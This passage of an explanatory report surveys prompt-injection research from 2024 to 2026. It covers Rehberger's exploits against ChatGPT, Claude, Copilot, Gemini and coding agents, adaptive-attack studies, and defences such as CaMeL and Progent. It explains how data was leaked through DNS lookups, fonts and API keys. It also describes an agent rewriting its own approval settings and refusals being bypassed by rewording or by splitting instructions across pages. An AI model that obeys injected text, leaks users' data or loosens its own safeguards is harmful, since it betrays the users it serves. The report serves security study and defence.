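Rehberger also returns to old fixes and finds that a gap in one can become more serious as the product changes. OpenAI later let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and placed details of recent ones in the text the model reads before each new chat. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger describes a malicious PDF that made ChatGPT send those details to his Azure storage account. He built the attack quickly because OpenAI had still not closed the gap in url_safe he had reported in October 2024. Before publishing, he asked OpenAI several times about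 a fix and received no update, so he left out the exact wording of the injected text.

Researchers other than Rehberger have found similar gaps. In April 2025, Tenable (2025) reported that instructions in a user's search history could make Gemini offer a link that carried saved memories or the user's location to an outside site. Google, which had already restricted images, responded by withdrawing the vulnerable version of the model, a more drastic step than blocking one way for data to leave.

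### The attempts that nobody publishes

Rehberger's posts are mostly about attacks that worked. On his blog, Embrace The Red, he sometimes mentions failures, such as the ten tries he needed for Bard or the "sporadic success" he had with Markdown in AI Studio before he tried HTML. But he does not systematically count his attempts, and he may never write about a product he tested without success. A video of a successful attack also doesn't show whether it works every time or once in fifty tries.

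For that reason, his cases can't show whether assistants are becoming harder to attack. Gavish's statement that training has lowered the success rate is consistent with every exploit Rehberger has published, because a determined researcher can keep trying until something works. A criminal can do the same, so a single success still matters. But an ordinary user's risk also depends on how often an attack works and how many people try it.

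Failed repairs do not prove that a solution is impossible. Some of these companies had not tried to solve the problem Rehberger reported. OpenAI closed his first report on false memories as a matter of model safety, and Google gave the Gemini attack a low priority. Their inaction is better evidence of their priorities than of how difficult a repair would have been.

Rehberger's stronger reason to expect trouble is that language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. His exploits illustrate that weakness, but they can't rule out a future model that reliably separates instructions from data. Some defences can also work without such a model. In the Einstein case, a confirmation box from the application could have kept the false memory out even though Gemini had followed the document's instructions.

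## August 2025 to December 2026: AI agents put the case to the test

During 2025 Rehberger turned from chatbots to agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling one tool after another. A coding agent reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands, often on the programmer's own computer. An attacker who injects instructions into the agent may gain control of the computer as well as a copy of the conversation.

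Rehberger published the cases from this period on his blog, and outlets such as heise online and SecurityWeek covered some of them. Goodin also kept writing on the theme, including a January 2026 story with "a vicious cycle in AI" in its headline. This period is a harder test of his argument than the chatbot flaws were, because researchers had by then designed defences against prompt injection and begun to measure how well they worked.

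### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a report almost every day. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on fifteen named products, most of them coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Devin. According to the project's website, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), one of his aims was to pressure companies that did not respond to reports.

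Rehberger calls the pattern behind the worst attacks the AI Kill Chain. Injected text takes over the model, the model becomes a confused deputy that misuses its access for the attacker, and the application then runs whatever tool the model calls. Many agents try to prevent the last step by asking the user to approve risky actions, but several of his attacks worked because some actions didn't require approval.

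Claude Code, for example, ran a short list of supposedly harmless commands without asking the user for permission. Some of these commands look up the internet address of a domain name. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server that answers those lookups. If the agent looks up a name made of a stolen password followed by the attacker's domain, the attacker receives the password. Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June, according to the slides for his talk that December (Rehberger (2025), in *Agentic ProbLLMs*). Amazon's agent had the same flaw, which Amazon also fixed.

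GitHub Copilot needed the user's approval to run commands, but not to write files in the project folder, including the one that held its own settings. Injected text could make Copilot turn on a setting that approved every later command. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed this on 12 August 2025. In September, Rehberger showed that preventing each agent from changing its own settings was not enough. As Willison explains, if two agents work on the same computer, one can rewrite the other's settings and remove its restrictions.

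Willison (2025) writes in *The Summer of Johann* that Devin had no protection at all against injected text that made it run commands. The model itself did often refuse when a single web page contained the instructions for the whole attack, but Rehberger found that it complied consistently when he split them between two pages.

For the last post of the month, Rehberger built AgentHopper, a proof-of-concept virus. When a programmer's agent reads an infected project, it infects other projects on the same computer. The virus spreads further when colleagues download those projects and open them with their own agents. Because different agents have different flaws, Rehberger wrote the injected text with separate conditional instructions for each product. He required manual approval for each step of the spread and confined the virus to demonstration projects.

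Other researchers got similar results with more systematic testing. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes an automated test of Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real software projects. The researchers put malicious instructions in a file of coding rules, gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded the commands it ran. They found the weakness across programming languages, tools and underlying models, and concluded that it was an architectural flaw rather than a bug in one product.

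### Which flaws the companies fixed

Halfway through the month, Willison wrote that companies had left an "alarming number" of flaws open after 90 or 120 days' notice. He thought fixing most of them would have made the products much less useful. By December, companies had fixed many of the flaws, some within weeks, according to heise online's *39C3*, a report on Rehberger's talk at a hacker congress in Germany. OpenAI had also closed the gap in url_safe that let ChatGPT send data to Azure.

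Google was slower. Rehberger had told it in February 2024 that its models obeyed invisible text, but in December 2025 it still did not filter the characters for developers who built on Gemini. He found that Gemini 3 followed such text better than Gemini 2.5 had. When Google released Antigravity, a programming tool, in November 2025, it listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues it was working on.

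At the congress, Rehberger told a questioner that nobody could get past the companies' repairs by rewording an attack. This suggests that such repairs can be more than temporary. If an agent has to ask before it changes its settings, the rule holds however persuasive the injected text is. But an agent has many tools, and companies had mostly been adding these rules one at a time, after someone reported a flaw.

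### A permitted address and the wrong account

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic connected Claude's Code Interpreter, an isolated environment in which Claude runs programs, to the internet. By default Claude could reach only a short list of addresses, most of them for downloading software. Rehberger noticed that the first address on the list was Anthropic's own service for developers, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Developers can store files there, and a secret key determines whose account a file goes into.

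In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document from an attacker. Claude follows instructions in the document to copy the user's last conversation into a file and upload it to Anthropic. The upload uses a key the attacker supplied, so the file arrives in the attacker's account. A single upload can hold 30 megabytes, far more than the few words or short summaries that his early image leaks carried.

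The restriction worked as Anthropic had designed it, and Claude never contacted an address outside the list. But it limited only the addresses Claude could contact, and an attacker can also have an account on a shared service. Rehberger had used the same weakness against Bard with Google's Apps Script and against ChatGPT with Azure. He suggested that Anthropic let Claude connect only to the logged-in user's account, which would work even if Claude followed every instruction in the document.

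The attack worked against Claude the first time, but Claude then refused it repeatedly, apparently because a key in the text looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually got past the refusals by making the request look more innocent.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme, much as OpenAI had done with his first report on false memories. He objected, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and said it had closed the report because of a mistake in its process.

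That settled whether researchers could report the problem, but not how Anthropic would fix it. SecurityWeek reported in *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* that it had asked the company whether it planned a mitigation. Anthropic's documentation already warned of the danger and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, but few people who ask for a summary will supervise the program that produces it.

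### How a font leaked email from Copilot

Rehberger's next large case was in Microsoft 365 Copilot and is listed as CVE-2026-24299 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains how he combined several of his older techniques against Copilot. Microsoft had been the first to fix his image leak in 2023.

In the autumn of 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could write a web page and preview it inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images, but a web page can also load a font from another server, and the font's address can carry stolen data just as an image's can. Microsoft's list of permitted servers was looser for fonts than for images, and it varied between Word, Excel and the other programs that contain Copilot. Users normally had to open the preview themselves, but injected text could make Copilot open it for them.

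In one demonstration, the user opened a shared Word document and typed only "hi there". Copilot followed instructions in the document, searched the user's mailbox for an email containing a code, and put the email's contents into a font's URL. Unlike the 2024 Copilot attack, this one did not require the user to click a link.

Microsoft had also given Copilot a long-term memory and turned it on by default. Rehberger carried out a SpAIware attack on this office product by reusing the Einstein document and the delayed tool invocation that had worked on Gemini. This time the assistant saved an instruction to leak any password the user mentioned in later conversations. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory still left no entry in the audit log, so an employer would have had trouble finding out whose assistant an attacker had altered.

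Rehberger reported the leak on 16 October 2025. Microsoft fixed the memory attack in December and the font leak on 5 March 2026. OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 5.3 out of 10. It rates the possible loss of confidential data as high, but the attack is complex and needs a user to take part.

Rehberger repeats his earlier advice to restrict an assistant's outgoing connections, since the injection itself has no deterministic fix. The Copilot flaw shows how much work that takes, because Microsoft had blocked images but missed fonts. He recommends that Microsoft adopt a stricter rule, which he says Google and ChatGPT already use, that lets the assistant open an address on its own only if a search engine already lists it as public. An address containing a freshly stolen password would not be listed, though Rehberger warns that small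 amounts of data can still get out.

The memory problem came back in the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed false memories there on 6 December 2025. That month the security company Varonis reported another way to plant them, according to the United Nations University. A user only had to ask Copilot to summarise a malicious page, and the planted instructions survived a change of password or device. Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

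### The absence of a disaster

Rehberger thinks companies are getting used to these risks. In a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he borrows sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for when an organisation relaxes a safety rule, suffers no harm and comes to see the relaxed rule as normal. People have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on this process. He argues that companies let AI models take serious actions based on text from strangers, and drop human checks because "it worked last time."

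Willison (2025), discussing the essay, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection while it had caused no economic damage large enough to make headlines. The catalogue entry for the Copilot flaw likewise lists its exploitation as "none". That entry covers only one flaw, and an attack on a memory that keeps no audit log could easily go unnoticed. Still, Rehberger's argument shows only that a lack of recorded harm does not prove agents are safe. It does not show that they are dangerous.

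Others have also used the phrase. In August 2026, Fowler (2026) applied it in *Fragments* to AI companies that had failed to contain their models during tests of cyberattack skills, a wider problem than prompt injection. The same month, Rehberger reported an attack that got past Claude Code's automatic approval check about 80% of the time. Willison first presented the attack as prompt injection, but corrected himself after a reader pointed out that Claude had not followed malicious instructions from the website.

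### Twelve defences against a patient attacker

By the end of 2025, official bodies and at least one large AI company were expressing the same view as Goodin. On 8 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model.

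Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025) and compared it to scams on the web. OpenAI was discussing Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, and was optimistic that it could keep reducing the risk by finding attacks early and training the model against them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. Both statements can be true, since people live with web scams by making them rarer and less profitable.

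It is hard to know how much rarer, because the usual tests are too easy. Researchers typically test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead reports tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. It also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

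They broke all twelve of the defences they examined, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and some were meant to stop users from making a model produce forbidden material.

| Type of defence | Example | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that marks or repeats the trusted text | Spotlighting | As low as 1% with fixed attacks, above 95% with adaptive ones |
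| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% with fixed attacks, 96% with adaptive ones |
| A separate model that filters out attacks | PIGuard, the most resistant filter | 71% with adaptive attacks |
| A hidden check the attacker should not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human competitors collectively succeeded on every one. These figures describe a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, direct feedback from the filter, so they don't measure how likely a malicious email is to fool someone's assistant. But they do show that an attack success rate of 1% or 2% on a standard test does little to predict how often attacks will succeed once attackers study the defence.

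Persistence also helps attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so Claude seems to have resisted some attacks fairly consistently. Later models may do better, but a company that receives thousands of emails a day still needs to know the rate for many attempts, because a low rate for one doesn't guarantee that the company is safe.

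In July 2026, researchers made a stronger claim in a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argued that nobody can make language models fully secure, because of how the models identify who is giving them instructions. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes MIT Technology Review's account of the paper. The researchers' examples showed models giving out dangerous information, but confusion about who is giving instructions also underlies prompt injection.

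### Defences that do not trust the model

None of the twelve defences limited what an agent could do after an injection succeeded. A second group of designs puts an ordinary program between the model and its tools to set such limits, on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions.

The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, so that the one planning the work never reads untrusted text. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and a conventional program checks the labels before any tool runs. In the example of the traveller who asked for a summary of hotel reviews, a reviewer could still distort the summary, but the label on the booking code would stop the assistant from sending the code to the reviewer's server.

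That remaining weakness is deliberate. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers do not try to prevent misleading text and found indirect ways for data to leak from their own system. Any design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions also has a practical problem. When a user asks an assistant to read an email and add the meeting in it to the calendar, a stranger's text has to influence what the assistant does. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, which has the drawback already seen with Gemini.

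Narisetty and colleagues of the security company LaunchSafe tested a simpler design called Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do for the current task. In their tests with a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically to deceive Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. But with Progent, the agent completed only 27.1% of its legitimate tasks, down from 45.2%, and needed about fifteen times as many calls to the model.

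The researchers describe the result as one small data point. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, and its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it in the first place. LaunchSafe also bases its own products on this type of defence. The test somewhat supports the idea that a fixed rule is harder to beat than a filter, but nobody had yet attacked these designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the first twelve defences.

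Mathematical proof offers a different kind of assurance, because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) presents a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label that follows the data through each step. A computer has checked the proofs about how the labels behave. In a standard set of banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and switching those checks on halved CaMeL's score. So, at least for banking tasks, strong protection need not reduce an agent's usefulness as much as Progent's results suggest. However, the proofs cover only how labelled data moves, and they don't guarantee that every attack will fail.

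Deciding what such a promise should contain is difficult. The strictest rule is that untrusted text must have no effect on what an agent does or reveals. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers this too strong, because an agent that followed it could not put the emailed meeting in the calendar. He proposes comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the imaginary agent lacks.

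Dongol used a proof checker to prove that some agent designs with common safeguards, including user approvals, spending limits and pairs of models, meet this standard and others do not. If a design passes, prompt injection cannot make it leak more data, whatever the injected text contains. It may still leak data for other reasons. For example, if the user's own plan includes sending a private file to the wrong person, the imaginary agent would send it too.
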